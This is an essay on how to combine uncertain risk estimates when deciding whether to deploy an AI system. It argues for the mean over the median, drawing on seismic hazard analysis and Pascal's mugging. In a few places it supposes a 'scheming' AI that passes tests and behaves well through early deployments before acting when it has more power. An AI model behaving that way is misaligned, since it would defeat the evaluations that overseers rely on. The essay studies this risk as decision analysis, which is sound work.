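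Confidence in the estimate makes no difference to a single choice, though this may still seem odd. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) compares an ordinary coin with one made in a crooked gambler's basement. The second coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. Most people feel much less sure about it, but its average chance of heads is also 50%, so a rational person would bet on its next toss as they would on the ordinary coin's. The coins differ in how far new evidence could move the estimate. That can matter when there will be more tosses or time to investigate, but the premise of a single choice rules out both.

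### A decision about deployment

Suppose deploying a system brings a benefit of 1, a catastrophe would bring a loss of 50, and not deploying is worth zero. If the risk of catastrophe is *p*, deployment has an expected value of 1 − 50*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 2%.

| Theory | Weight | Conditional risk | Expected value of deploying | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, benign generalisation | 0.45 | 0.1% | +0.95 | +0.43 |
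| B, small correctable failures | 0.30 | 1% | +0.50 | +0.15 |
| C, systematic reward-seeking | 0.19 | 10% | −4.00 | −0.76 |
| D, scheming by default | 0.06 | 80% | −39.00 | −2.34 |
| All theories | 1.00 | | | −2.52 |

The mean risk of 7.0% is well above the limit, so deployment is not justified. The median of 1% is below it, so a person who follows the median deploys and expects a net gain of 0.5. But by their own weights, the expected value of deploying is about −2.5, a loss two and a half times the benefit they sought.

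With a yes-or-no limit like this one, following the median is equivalent to holding a vote in which each theory's share of the votes is its weight. Deployment wins by 75 to 25. But the vote doesn't account for how much is at stake on each side. Deploying gains less than 1 if theory A or B is true, and loses 39 on average if theory D is.

In this example, the mean is more cautious than the median but less cautious than the 84th or 95th percentile. A rule based on the mean allows deployment as long as the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 14 times the benefit. The limit is 100 times for the median, 10 times for the 84th percentile and 1.25 times for the 95th. If the harm were 5 instead of 50, a rule based on the 95th percentile would still forbid deployment, although the expected value of deploying would be +0.65.

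People often want to use a high fractile because the stakes are high. In expected utility theory, the stakes are reflected in the size of the loss. Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than 50 should use a larger number, and with a loss above 100 they would decide not to deploy even if they used the median. Raising the probability as well would count the same worry twice.

The premise that every catastrophe is equally harmful is easy to relax. Suppose a catastrophe under theory D would be a permanent loss of human control, with a harm of 50, while one under any other theory would be a recoverable disaster, with a harm of 10. Multiplying each theory's weight, risk and harm and adding the results gives an expected harm of 2.62, so deployment has an expected value of −1.62. The mean risk alone no longer settles whether to deploy, but the quantity that replaces it is still a mean,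 taken over harms instead of probabilities.

### Do the branches cover everything?

The premise that exactly one branch is true looks more vulnerable, since nobody can list every possible theory of advanced AI. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest a way to satisfy it without a complete list. They point out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is flawed, so exactly one of these two branches is true.

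In their example, a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed, but that case has only a thousandth of the weight, so the median would still be one in a billion.

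The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that a hidden flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. This is true of risks in general, but when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher.

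The same arithmetic applies to a person who is entirely convinced of theory A. If they allow a 5% chance that their case for benign generalisation is wrong, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is, their estimate rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. The same assumptions lower the estimate of a person entirely convinced of theory D from 80% to 76.5%. Doubt about one's own argument moves extreme estimates towards the middle, and the proportional change is far larger for very low estimates.

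In earthquake engineering, Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question whether logic trees meet their requirements in practice. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, answers this kind of criticism by redefining the weights. Musson argues that models are never strictly true, so a model's weight should be the probability that it is the best of those under consideration, and exactly one of them must be the best.

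This makes the weights behave like probabilities, but it leaves a gap in the derivation, which multiplies each weight by the risk *given* that branch. If theory B is merely the best of four poor theories, the risk may not be 1%. An analyst who reads the weights Musson's way still has to consider how wrong the best theory might be, and so needs a branch for flawed arguments.

Engineers have most disputed the premise that the weights are probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a practical reply. The essay compares AI risk with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against its launch. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. With the costs above, anybody who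 deploys on the basis of expected value is acting as if the risk is below 2%, whether or not they have written down a number.

### The arguments of McGuire, Cornell, Toro and Musson

After Abrahamson and Bommer proposed using fractiles for very rare earthquake shaking, McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that the mean is always preferable when a decision needs a single number. They argued that the mean fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents set by safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

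Part of their case, as Mäntyniemi and colleagues summarise it, is that means make it easy to combine earthquakes with other hazards, such as strong winds. Adding medians can badly understate the combined risk. Suppose two unrelated hazards each cause either no accidents, with a weight of 0.6, or 0.1 accidents a year, with a weight of 0.4. The mean is 0.04 for each hazard and 0.08 for the two together. The median is zero for each hazard but 0.1 for the two together, because there is only a 36% chance that both are harmless. A regulator who checked only the two separate medians would conclude that there was no risk.

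McGuire argued in 1993 that using the mean allows regulators to meet a safety goal across all their sites. If each of 50 plants has a mean accident frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected number of accidents across the group is 1 in 2,000 a year. This holds even if every plant relies on the same mistaken model, although the accidents would then be more likely to cluster.

McGuire, Cornell and Toro also addressed the complaint that a few extreme branches can dominate the mean. They argued that analysts should screen out an implausible model or give it a low weight, rather than keep it in the tree and then choose a fractile that is insensitive to it. Musson and Sargeant (2007), in *Eurocode 8 seismic hazard zoning maps for the UK*, more bluntly call it logically inconsistent to include something in a model and then take steps to disable it.

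In the deployment example, the decision does not depend on theory D. Removing it and scaling up the other three weights in proportion still leaves a mean of 2.4% and a negative expected value for deployment, about −0.2. Theory C is enough to rule out deployment. The median stays at 1%, so someone who looked only at the median would miss this.

Screening requires some way of telling implausible models from unpopular ones. *Objective Validation of Seismic Hazard Source Models* (Musson, 2004) proposes using each model to simulate earthquake histories and comparing them with the real one. In one example, a made-up model of northern England looked reasonable, but its simulations usually produced too many earthquakes. The area had nine above magnitude 4 in about 200 years, whereas 1,000 simulated histories of the same length averaged 15, and 925 of them had more than nine. Musson concluded that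 the mismatch was a reason to carefully re-examine how the analyst had fitted the model, though not necessarily to reject it.

A test of this kind could count against theory B if AI systems rarely failed in the small ways it predicts, but it would be much weaker evidence against theory D, because schemers would pass the test. The advice to screen out bad models is therefore sound, but it is hardest to follow for theory D, which contributes most to the mean.

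Musson has two further arguments against fractiles. One is that the median is arbitrary, since there is no reason to prefer the 50th percentile to the 55th or the 60th. The other comes from simulation. A program can generate millions of years of earthquakes, choosing among the branches in proportion to their weights, and record the strongest shaking at a site in each year. In 10 million simulated years, the shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 is the level exceeded in 1,000 of those years. The answer matches the mean hazard curve, even though the program never calculates a mean over branches.

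In 100,000 simulated worlds, theory A would be true in 45,000 and produce 45 catastrophes. Theory B would produce 300, theory C 1,900 and theory D 4,800, so catastrophe would occur in 7,045 worlds, or 7.0%. This illustrates that the mean is the probability of catastrophe implied by the whole set of beliefs, while the median is the probability if theory B is true. But the example adds little to the derivation as an argument, because choosing theories in proportion to their weights already treats the weights as probabilities. It will not persuade anyone who rejects that premise.

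### The same beliefs with a different median

Another argument for the mean is that it stays the same when an analyst relabels chance as epistemic uncertainty, or the reverse, while the fractiles change. In 1997 the National Academies panel illustrated this with two ways to model earthquakes in the eastern United States. An analyst can treat the earthquakes as scattered at random over a region, or as the product of particular faults whose number, position and orientation are uncertain. Because so little is known about the faults, both models give about the same mean hazard, but their fractiles can be very different.

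The same thing can happen with AI. The example so far has treated the four theories as rival accounts of a fixed fact about how training works. An analyst could instead use one model in which training randomly produces a system of type A, B, C or D, with chances of 45%, 30%, 19% and 6% respectively. That model has a single branch with a risk of 7.0%, so every fractile is 7.0%. A model at the other extreme would be so detailed that it left nothing to chance, and the risk on every branch would be either zero or 100%.

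| Description of the same beliefs | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Decision if the median must be below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rival theories | 7.0% | 1% | 80% | Deploy |
| One model, with types arising by chance | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | Do not deploy |
| Full detail, with no chance left | 7.0% | 0% | 100% | Deploy |

The median rises from 1% to 7.0% between the first row and the second, and the decision reverses, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind about the probability of catastrophe for this system. A company that had to pass a test based on the median could do so by choosing a more detailed model. Pearl attributes the general point to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who warned that cleverly choosing the events on which an estimate depends can produce any spread of confidence around the same probability.

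A defender of the median could reply that analysts should not be free to choose whatever description they like, and Pearl offers a restriction. In his example, a hidden bell will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. Anyone who knew whether the bell had rung would be certain about the coin, but the bell's existence does not make people less confident that the probability of heads is 50%. Pearl concludes that a measure of confidence should include an event's causes but not its consequences.

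That excludes some of the stranger descriptions but leaves open how finely to divide the causes. Pearl grants that a model containing all of Newtonian mechanics would leave hardly any room for chance in a coin toss. A regulator could fix the level of detail by convention, and the National Academies panel accepts that sticking to one class of models makes the distinction more stable. But decisions based on the median would then depend partly on that convention, which equally reasonable people might have set differently.

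The panel concluded that the mean is the only acceptable basis for decisions about projects for which the mean is likely to stay about the same over their lifetime. It limited the conclusion to these projects because a later rise in the mean could force an expensive refit.

### When a fractile is the right answer

Musson's charge that the median is arbitrary goes a little too far, because the median is the right answer to some questions. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that the best single number depends on the penalty for being wrong. The mean is best if the penalty is the square of the error, and the median is best if the penalty is the size of the error. If forecasts that are too low are penalised more per unit of error than forecasts that are too high, the best forecast is a fractile above the median.

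Gneiting shows that when people do not specify the penalty, the choice of error measure can determine which forecaster ranks higher. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" knows the true mean each day and forecasts it, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has a clearly lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the price is usually low and occasionally very high.

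For AI risk, it also matters whether one compares the forecast with the outcome (100% if a catastrophe happens, zero if it doesn't) or with the risk conditional on whichever theory turns out to be true.

| Penalty | Best forecast | Compared with what happens | Compared with the risk on the true theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Absolute error | Median | 0% | 1% |
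| Each point too low costs 19 times as much as each point too high | 95th percentile | 100% | 80% |

The median of 1% appears only in the last column. It is the best guess of the true theory's conditional risk for someone whose penalty is proportional to their error. Guessing 1% gives an average error of 6.9 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for guessing 7.0%. But nobody deciding whether to deploy faces that penalty. The harm comes from the catastrophe, and its size does not depend on how far an estimate is from the true theory's risk.

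Fractiles are appropriate when the decision is how much protection to buy. The standard model is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing the demand. In *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024), each unit of unmet demand costs *b* and each unsold unit costs *h*. Ordering one more unit saves *b* if demand exceeds the current order and wastes *h* otherwise. The seller should keep adding units until the expected saving equals the expected waste, which happens when the probability that the order covers demand is *b* ÷ (*b* + *h*). If a unit of shortage costs 19 times as much as a unit of excess, this probability is 19 ÷ 20, so the best order is the 95th percentile of demand.

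This does not conflict with the case for the mean. The seller is still maximising expected utility, and the fractile comes from the shape of the costs. It is also a fractile of outcomes, not the 95th percentile of the risk estimates, so an analyst has to use all the theories and their weights to work out the probability of each level of demand.

Suppose that containing an AI catastrophe would take 100 units of emergency capacity, and that none is needed otherwise. Each missing unit costs 19 and each idle unit costs 1. The expected cost is about 134 with no capacity (7.045% of 1,900) and about 93 with all 100 units. Buying all 100 is best because the mean risk, 7.0%, is above 5%, the level at which the two expected costs are equal. Moving 2 points of weight from theory D to theory C cuts the 95th percentile of the risk estimates to 10%, but it lowers the mean only to 5.6%, so buying all 100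 units is still best.

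## Objections to the mean: uncertain weights and extreme branches

The case for the mean depends on reading the weights as probabilities. In 2005 the engineering seismologists Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued against that reading in an opinion note about the very rare shaking that matters at nuclear plants and at Yucca Mountain. According to Mäntyniemi and colleagues, Abrahamson and Bommer held that a weight expresses confidence in a model rather than the probability that the model is true. They also found the mean unstable, because for very rare shaking the mean curve rises above high fractiles and leads to extremely strong design motions. They conceded that a very high answer alone does not justify using a different curve.

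### Confidence in a model

Multiplying theory D's weight of 0.06 by its risk makes sense if the weight is the probability that the theory is true. If the weight is more like a grade for how well people have argued for the theory, the product has no obvious meaning. A fractile only requires adding up weights, so someone who reads them as confidence can still say "we are at least 84% confident that the risk is no higher than 10%".

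Marks don't add up properly either. Suppose a panel thinks the four theories are equally well argued and gives each a weight of 0.25. The mean is then 22.8% and the median 1%. Somebody then publishes a second version of theory D, also with a risk of 80%, and the panel marks it as highly as the others. Each weight is now 0.2, so the mean rises by half to 34.2% and the median rises tenfold to 10%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Switching to a fractile therefore doesn't help if the weights are only marks.

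Real seismic models overlap in a similar way. Mäntyniemi and colleagues point out that different ground-motion models can rely on the same recordings. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore want each model's weight to reflect both the experts' confidence in it and its correlation with the other models. Anybody weighing theories C and D would have to make the same adjustment if the evidence for both came from the same few experiments.

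Bommer's later account of the weights is easier to reconcile with the mean. In *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2012), Bommer holds that the branches and their weights must together represent an underlying continuous distribution. Such weights must add up like probabilities, whatever they are called. On this view, theory D's 80% stands for a range of high risks, perhaps 60% to 100%, and 0.06 is the degree of belief that the true figure lies in that range. The mean is then accurate only if 80% is close to the average over that range. Bommer also thought the field's most serious challenge might be a shortage of qualified experts, which is a problem for every summary of their weights.

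I think the objection is right on one point, that a weighted average of numbers nobody meant as probabilities is not anyone's probability of catastrophe. The remedy is to ask the experts for probabilities.

Some people will reply that they can't give a precise probability. Suppose someone says only that the weight of theory D is between 0.02 and 0.10, and scales the other three weights to fit. The mean then lies between 3.9% and 10.1%. If this person thinks the two ends of the range are equally likely, the overall mean is 7.0% again, because the mean changes linearly with the weight. The whole range is above the 2% limit in the deployment example. Vagueness about a weight matters most when the range of means includes the limit.

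### One unknown coin

Marzocchi and colleagues object to the mean for a different reason. In a seismic logic tree, the same branch is correct every time. Similarly, one version of their coin example uses the same unknown coin for every toss. The long-run frequency of heads will then be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not the weighted average of 54%. They conclude that the mean hazard is not the true hazard and that seismologists should stop treating it as if it were.

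This affects how scientists test a model. Suppose the coin in use is the one that lands heads 30% of the time, and 100 tosses produce 30 heads. That is nearly five standard deviations below the 54 heads that the average implies, so a test of the average alone would reject the analysis, even though the tree included the right coin with a weight of 0.25. Marzocchi and colleagues warn that tests of mean hazard can lead scientists to reject reliable models in this way.

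They propose "ensemble modelling" instead. The analyst treats the branches as a sample from a wider distribution of possible estimates, infers that distribution, and reports all of it. If someone insists on a single number, they say, the mean is no more or less legitimate than the median or the mode. In a conference abstract, Marzocchi and colleagues say that percentiles, including the median, also raise theoretical difficulties in a logic tree.

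I agree with them about frequencies, but a person facing a single decision is not trying to predict a frequency. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the next toss lands heads. Before the toss, the ticket is worth about £54 whether somebody has just drawn the coin or has been using it for years, because the buyer has the same information. Exactly half the weight lies on the two coins with a chance of heads of 0.4 or less, so the median is 0.4 by the rule used for the four theories. Someone who priced the ticket at the median would sell it for £40 and lose about £14 on average. Any number between 0.4 and 0.7 also has half the weight on either side, so the distribution doesn't determine a single median.

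The same is true of a single decision to deploy an AI system, even though none of the four theories gives a risk of 7.0%. A long series of deployments under the same unknown theory is a harder problem, as is a long series of tosses.

### Why the mean climbs when events are rare

Abrahamson and Bommer's objection about instability doesn't depend on what the weights mean. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas note that the upward drift of the mean curve seen at the Finnish plant site is common.

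For example, suppose 90% of the weight is on models in which shaking becomes 100 times rarer each time its strength doubles, and 10% is on models in which it becomes only 10 times rarer. The frequencies below are per million years.

| Shaking | Models with 90% of the weight | Models with 10% of the weight | Mean | Mean ÷ median | Share of the mean from the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 100 | 200 | 110 | 1.1 | 18% |
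| 0.2 g | 1 | 20 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 69% |
| 0.4 g | 0.01 | 2 | 0.21 | 21 | 96% |

The weights are the same in every row. At 0.1 g the two groups of models nearly agree, so the minority hardly affects the mean. At 0.4 g the majority's frequency is so low that almost all of the mean comes from the minority. The 84th percentile equals the median here, so the mean is 21 times both.

Something similar would happen with the four AI theories if safety research succeeded against ordinary failures but not scheming, cutting the conditional risk tenfold under theories A, B and C and leaving it unchanged under theory D. The median would fall from 1% to 0.1% and the 84th percentile from 10% to 1%, but the mean would fall only from 7.0% to 5.0%. The mean would then be five times the 84th percentile, and theory D would contribute 96% of it.

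It would be odd to call this a defect, since the mean would correctly reflect that most of the remaining risk lay where the research hadn't helped. But nearly all of the mean would now depend on two numbers, the weight of theory D and its conditional risk, and the mean would be unreliable if those numbers were. This is the most convincing form of Abrahamson and Bommer's worry.

In the seismic case, part of the problem arose within the individual branches. Strasser, Bommer and Abrahamson (2004), in *The Need for Upper Bounds on Seismic Ground Motion*, trace it to the way engineers usually describe the scatter of real shaking around a model's prediction, as a lognormal distribution with no upper limit. In their example, cutting this distribution off at three standard deviations above the average instead of six makes almost no difference at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, but the choice of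 cut-off controls the result at 1 in 10 million or rarer.

The Yucca Mountain study calculated ground motions for annual probabilities as low as 1 in 100 million, with no cut-off on their scatter. For a hypothetical surface site, the mean peak ground velocity was about 6.5 metres per second at 1 in 10 million and about 13 at 1 in 100 million. When engineers scaled up real earthquake records to match the hazard at 1 in 10 million, some reached accelerations of 20 g. Strasser and colleagues call the computed motions extremely high and probably unphysical. Using the median curve would not have solved the problem, since every branch with unlimited scatter has the same kind of tail.

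### Tiny probabilities and unlimited losses

A more general worry is that a branch with almost no weight can determine the decision if its stakes are high enough. Philosophers illustrate this with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for £10 and promises to come back tomorrow with a large reward. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth. The stranger then raises the promise until one trillionth of it is worth more than £10. If you maximise expected value and there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, you hand over the money.

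A decision theory is fanatical if, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, it ranks some large enough prize at that probability above the certain benefit. The same applies to losses. Suppose deploying an AI system brings a benefit of 1, and someone adds a fifth theory, with a weight of one in a million, on which deployment leads to a loss of a billion. The expected loss from this theory alone is 1,000, so the other four no longer matter. Someone else could add a sixth theory, equally unlikely, on which refusing to deploy leads to a loss of ten billion. The decision would then depend on two losses that nobody knows how to estimate.

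The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009, in work on climate change, that expected losses can grow without limit even when nobody invents a theory to produce that result. His argument requires a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a given loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Two distributions in which the loss is always at least 1 show the difference. In the first, the chance of a loss above *x* is 1 ÷ *x*². Losses between 1 and 10 contribute 1.8 to the expected loss, those between 10 and 100 contribute 0.18, and the total over all losses is 2. In the second, the chance is 1 ÷ *x*. Losses between 1 and 10 contribute 2.3, and each further tenfold range contributes another 2.3, so the expected loss is infinite, although the median loss is 2.

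Weitzman's fat tail comes from averaging over models. Each model might have a thin tail, but if there isn't enough data to tell how wide the true distribution is, an average over all the possible widths has a fat tail. Weitzman also assumed that welfare falls without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Together, these make the expected value of extra future consumption infinite. Taken literally, this means it is worth giving up almost any amount today to secure a little more for a ruined future. The expected value becomes finite if there is a limit to how bad a catastrophe can be.

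The median and other fractiles have an advantage here, because they exist even when the mean doesn't. But the problem is with the mean *loss*. The mean *risk* is an average of probabilities, so it can't exceed 100%, and a theory with a weight of one in a million can add at most 0.0001 percentage points to it. Fanaticism becomes a danger only when someone multiplies the risk by an enormous or unlimited loss.

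### Four remedies and their costs

Strasser and colleagues want to cut off the distribution of shaking at the strongest motion that is physically possible. A fault rupture can release only so much energy at a time, and soft soil fails before it can pass on very strong shaking. If this limit is correct, the cut-off removes only shaking that could not happen.

The limit is hard to determine. Early proposals put the maximum acceleration at 0.5 g or 0.75 g, and a later one at 1.8 g. The proposed limits rose roughly in step with the strongest shaking on record, though Strasser and colleagues allow that some proposals may have anticipated later recordings. One pair of researchers set the limit at two standard deviations above the average because stronger motions were unlikely. Strasser and colleagues object that unlikely motions are still possible, and that data sets commonly include points at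 least three standard deviations above the average.

In the AI example, the only bound that applies to every theory is that a probability can't exceed 100%, and theory D's 80% is within it. Anyone who wants a lower figure needs a reason why scheming systems would often fail to cause a catastrophe. That would be an argument about theory D's conditional risk, and anyone who accepted it should change the number in the table.

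At Yucca Mountain, EPA let analysts leave out any event with a probability below 1 in 100 million a year, which is a 0.01% chance in 10,000 years or about a 1% chance in a million years. When EPA extended the standards from 10,000 years to a million, some commenters wanted it to lower this cut-off by the same factor of 100, to 1 in 10 billion a year. Others questioned the need for any cut-off, since the calculation weights each event by its probability, which already reduces the influence of unlikely events.

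The commenters were right about the arithmetic. An event with a probability of 1 in 10 billion a year has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening within a million years. Even if its effects never faded, it would have to cause doses of 10,000 millisieverts a year to raise the mean dose by 1 millisievert, the limit for the later period.

EPA replied that nobody could estimate such probabilities. The Earth is about 4.6 billion years old, so an event that rare might well never have happened. The rocks at the site are only 10 to 12 million years old and might hold no trace of it. EPA also thought a lower cut-off would have let in scenarios too speculative for a reasonable test of the repository. I find this a persuasive reason to stop modelling at some point, but it doesn't show that the commenters' weighting was wrong.

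What a cut-off excludes also depends on how analysts group events. An event with a probability of 3 in 100 million a year is above EPA's line. If analysts divide it into four equally likely varieties, each falls below the line and all four can drop out, unless the rules specify how to group them. Omissions can also add up. If analysts leave out fifty independent events, each with a 1% chance of happening in a million years, the chance that at least one happens in that time is about 40%.

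**Discounting tiny probabilities.** A decision-maker could treat any probability below, say, one in a million as zero in every choice. This lets them refuse the mugger, but it has strange consequences. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe the problem using a sequence of trades. Suppose you are certain to receive a prize, and can swap it for a 99.9% chance of one that is a thousand times as good. You can then keep making such swaps, each time multiplying the prize by 1,000 and the chance by 0.999. Each swap looks worth making, but after 23,000 of them your chance of getting anything is about 1 in 10 billion.

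If you accept every swap and think the last position is better than the first, you are a fanatic. If you stop somewhere, you have to say that at that point a thousandfold larger prize doesn't make up for a 0.1% cut in your chance of winning it. If you approve of each swap but still prefer the first position to the last, your preferences are circular. All three options are uncomfortable, and the paradox doesn't settle which to choose.

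**Bounded utility.** A limit on how good or bad an outcome can be also limits what a mugger can offer. If no loss can be more than 10,000 times the benefit of deploying a system, a theory with a weight below 1 in 10,000 can't outweigh that benefit by itself. Bounded utility also makes Weitzman's expected loss finite and keeps the ordinary rules for combining probabilities.

If there is a limit on how bad an outcome can be rated, a catastrophe close to that limit is rated barely worse when it is made a thousand times larger, so the decision-maker would pay almost nothing to prevent the increase. Any particular limit is also hard to defend, because whoever sets it is choosing which improbable disasters can affect a decision.

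### A 6% branch is not a tiny probability

Theory D's weight of 6% is too large to dismiss worries about scheming AI as Pascal's mugging, as people sometimes do. That objection might be fair if the weight were one in a billion and the argument depended on trillions of future lives. But 6% is more than twice the chance of rolling a double six, and six times the total probability, over a million years, of an event right at EPA's cut-off.

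None of the four remedies helps here. A rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million, or even below 1%, leaves the mean at 7.0%. To exclude theory D, the cut-off would have to be above 6%, and someone who divided their belief equally among twenty theories would then have to ignore all of them. A limit on utility would change the deployment decision only if it capped the harm of the worst catastrophe at less than about 14 times the benefit of deploying one system. I doubt anyone would accept such a limit for human extinction.

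Someone who thinks theory D is far-fetched should give it less weight. If they cut its weight to 1 in 10,000 and scale up the others in proportion, the mean is 2.4%, and theory D contributes less than 0.01 percentage points of it. This is the Yucca Mountain commenters' point, and it works well for AI risk as long as the loss is finite. No rule about tiny probabilities can settle the main dispute, which is whether the evidence supports a weight of 6% or 1 in 10,000.

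### The chance that the analysis is wrong

The objections so far suggest that the mean is often too high. The point that Ord and colleagues make about flawed arguments suggests that a very low mean is often too low. If *f* is the chance of a serious mistake, *p* is the risk according to the analysis, and *q* is the risk if the analysis is mistaken, then the overall risk is

(1 − *f*)*p* + *fq*.

However small *p* is, the result can't be lower than *fq*. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the safe theories are mistaken, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if they are. That possibility adds 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percentage points, to the result. The table shows what happens when people with different beliefs move two percentage points of weight from the safe theories to a new branch with a 10% risk.

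| Original beliefs | Risk before | Risk after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety case that puts the risk at one in a million | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Certainty about theory A | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 |
| Theories A and B only, in their original proportions | 0.46% | 0.65% | 1.4 |
| All four theories | 7.0% | 7.2% | 1.03 |

Better modelling within the original analysis doesn't lower this floor, and neither does calculating *p* to more decimal places. If the risk is 10% when the analysis is mistaken, a developer who wants to claim an overall risk below one in a million has to be more than 99.999% sure that the analysis is right. Independent checks could help to justify that confidence.

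One could object that this argument puts a floor of 0.2% under every absurd prediction, but it doesn't, because *q* has to be a serious estimate of the risk without the argument in question. If a proof that the Moon won't fall into the sea tomorrow contains a mistake, the Moon is still extremely unlikely to fall, so *q* is tiny. For AI, the other theories provide a rough guide to *q*. Someone with the original weights who learned that theories A and B were both false would be left with C and D, whose average risk is 27%, so 10% looks like a modest choice.

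It also means people can count the same doubt twice. Someone who gives 25% of their belief to theories C and D has already allowed for the main ways the safe theories could be wrong. They should add the extra 0.2 points only for mistakes that none of the four theories covers.

EPA and Ord and colleagues start from much the same observation, that nobody can reliably estimate extremely low probabilities. EPA took this as a reason to leave very rare events out, while Ord and colleagues take it as a reason to raise the total. The two positions are compatible if a regulator lets analysts stop listing rare events one by one and adds a single allowance for everything they have missed. EPA also cited the International Commission on Radiological Protection's warning that estimates of overall probability are uncertain because nobody can foresee all the unlikely events that might start an accident.

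## When one number is not enough: repeated exposure, learning and caution about unknown odds

The case for acting on the mean covers a single decision by someone who treats belief in a theory like the odds on a die. But companies release AI systems repeatedly and learn from tests and experience in between. When decisions repeat or new evidence can arrive, the right quantity is still a mean, though nobody can calculate it from the 7.0% alone. Many people also dislike betting on odds they don't know, and they don't want to act on the mean at all.

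### Ten deployments under one theory

Suppose a company plans ten deployments. Under each theory, every deployment carries the conditional risk in the four-theory example, independently of the others. If the company treats each deployment as a separate 7.0% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.07045)¹⁰ = 51.8%.

The same theory governs all ten deployments, so the company has to work out the ten-deployment risk under each theory, 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and then take the average. Averaging *p* first and then applying the formula would be correct if a new theory were drawn at random before each deployment.

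| Theory | Weight | Risk of one deployment | Risk of ten deployments | Weight × risk of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, benign generalisation | 0.45 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| B, small correctable failures | 0.30 | 1% | 9.6% | 2.9% |
| C, systematic reward-seeking | 0.19 | 10% | 65.1% | 12.4% |
| D, scheming by default | 0.06 | 80% | almost 100% | 6.0% |
| All theories | 1.00 | 7.0% | | 21.7% |

The correct answer is 21.7%, less than half of the first figure. Theory D contributes 68% of the risk of one deployment but only 28% of the risk of ten, because under theory D a catastrophe would probably happen in the first deployment or two, so later ones add little risk. Theory C is now the largest contributor, at 57%. Over a hundred deployments the total risk is 48%, and theories B and C contribute equally.

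Another way to reach 21.7% is to follow the deployments one at a time. The first has a risk of 7.0%. If it goes well, that is strong evidence against theory D, so the theory's weight falls from 6% to 1.3% and the risk of the second deployment falls to 3.2%. The tenth, after nine safe ones, has a risk of 1.3%. The calculation that gives 51.8% ignores what the company would learn from each safe deployment.

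Sharing a theory can also increase the risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires two AI systems, each monitoring the other, to fail together, and each fails with the conditional risk in the table. Squaring the mean risk gives 0.5%. Squaring the risk under each theory and then averaging gives 4.0%, eight times as much, because a theory that implies a high risk for one system implies a high risk for the other too. Engineers meet the same problem in fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes "objective" dependence, where one failure makes another more likely, from "state-of-knowledge" dependence, where the same ignorance affects the estimates for several components. The AI example has only state-of-knowledge dependence, since neither system's failure makes the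 other's more likely.

The single-deployment mean does give the right *expected number* of catastrophes, which is 0.70 over ten deployments on either calculation. McGuire's argument about safety goals for a group of nuclear plants relies on this. The expected number is enough if accidents are recoverable and their losses add up, but not if the first catastrophe rules out any later ones.

The distinction between chance and ignorance has no effect on the mean for one decision, but it affects the risk of repeated deployments because it determines what they have in common. If each new system's type is a matter of chance, the risk over ten deployments is 51.8%. If the type is fixed but chance operates within each theory, the risk is 21.7%. If everything that decides between safety and catastrophe is a fixed fact, such as whether the standard safeguards work, every deployment has the same outcome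 as the first, so the risk of ten is the same 7.0% as the risk of one. An analyst who chooses among these assumptions is making a claim about the world that evidence could count against.

The independence assumption is especially doubtful for theory D. A schemer might behave well through nine deployments and act in the tenth, when it has more power. Nine safe deployments would then be much weaker evidence against theory D than the calculation implies, and the risk of the tenth could be far above 1.3%.

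A regulator might refuse one deployment but accept ten. Suppose each deployment brings a benefit of 1, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 30 and can happen only once. A single deployment has an expected value of about −1.1, so a regulator who considered only that one would refuse it. All ten together have an expected value of about +3.5, or +1.3 if the benefits count only when there is no catastrophe. The total is positive because most of the danger from theory D comes with the first deployment, while every deployment adds a benefit. Before accepting all ten, the regulator should ask whether a test could provide the same information as deployment without the exposure.

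### What a test is worth

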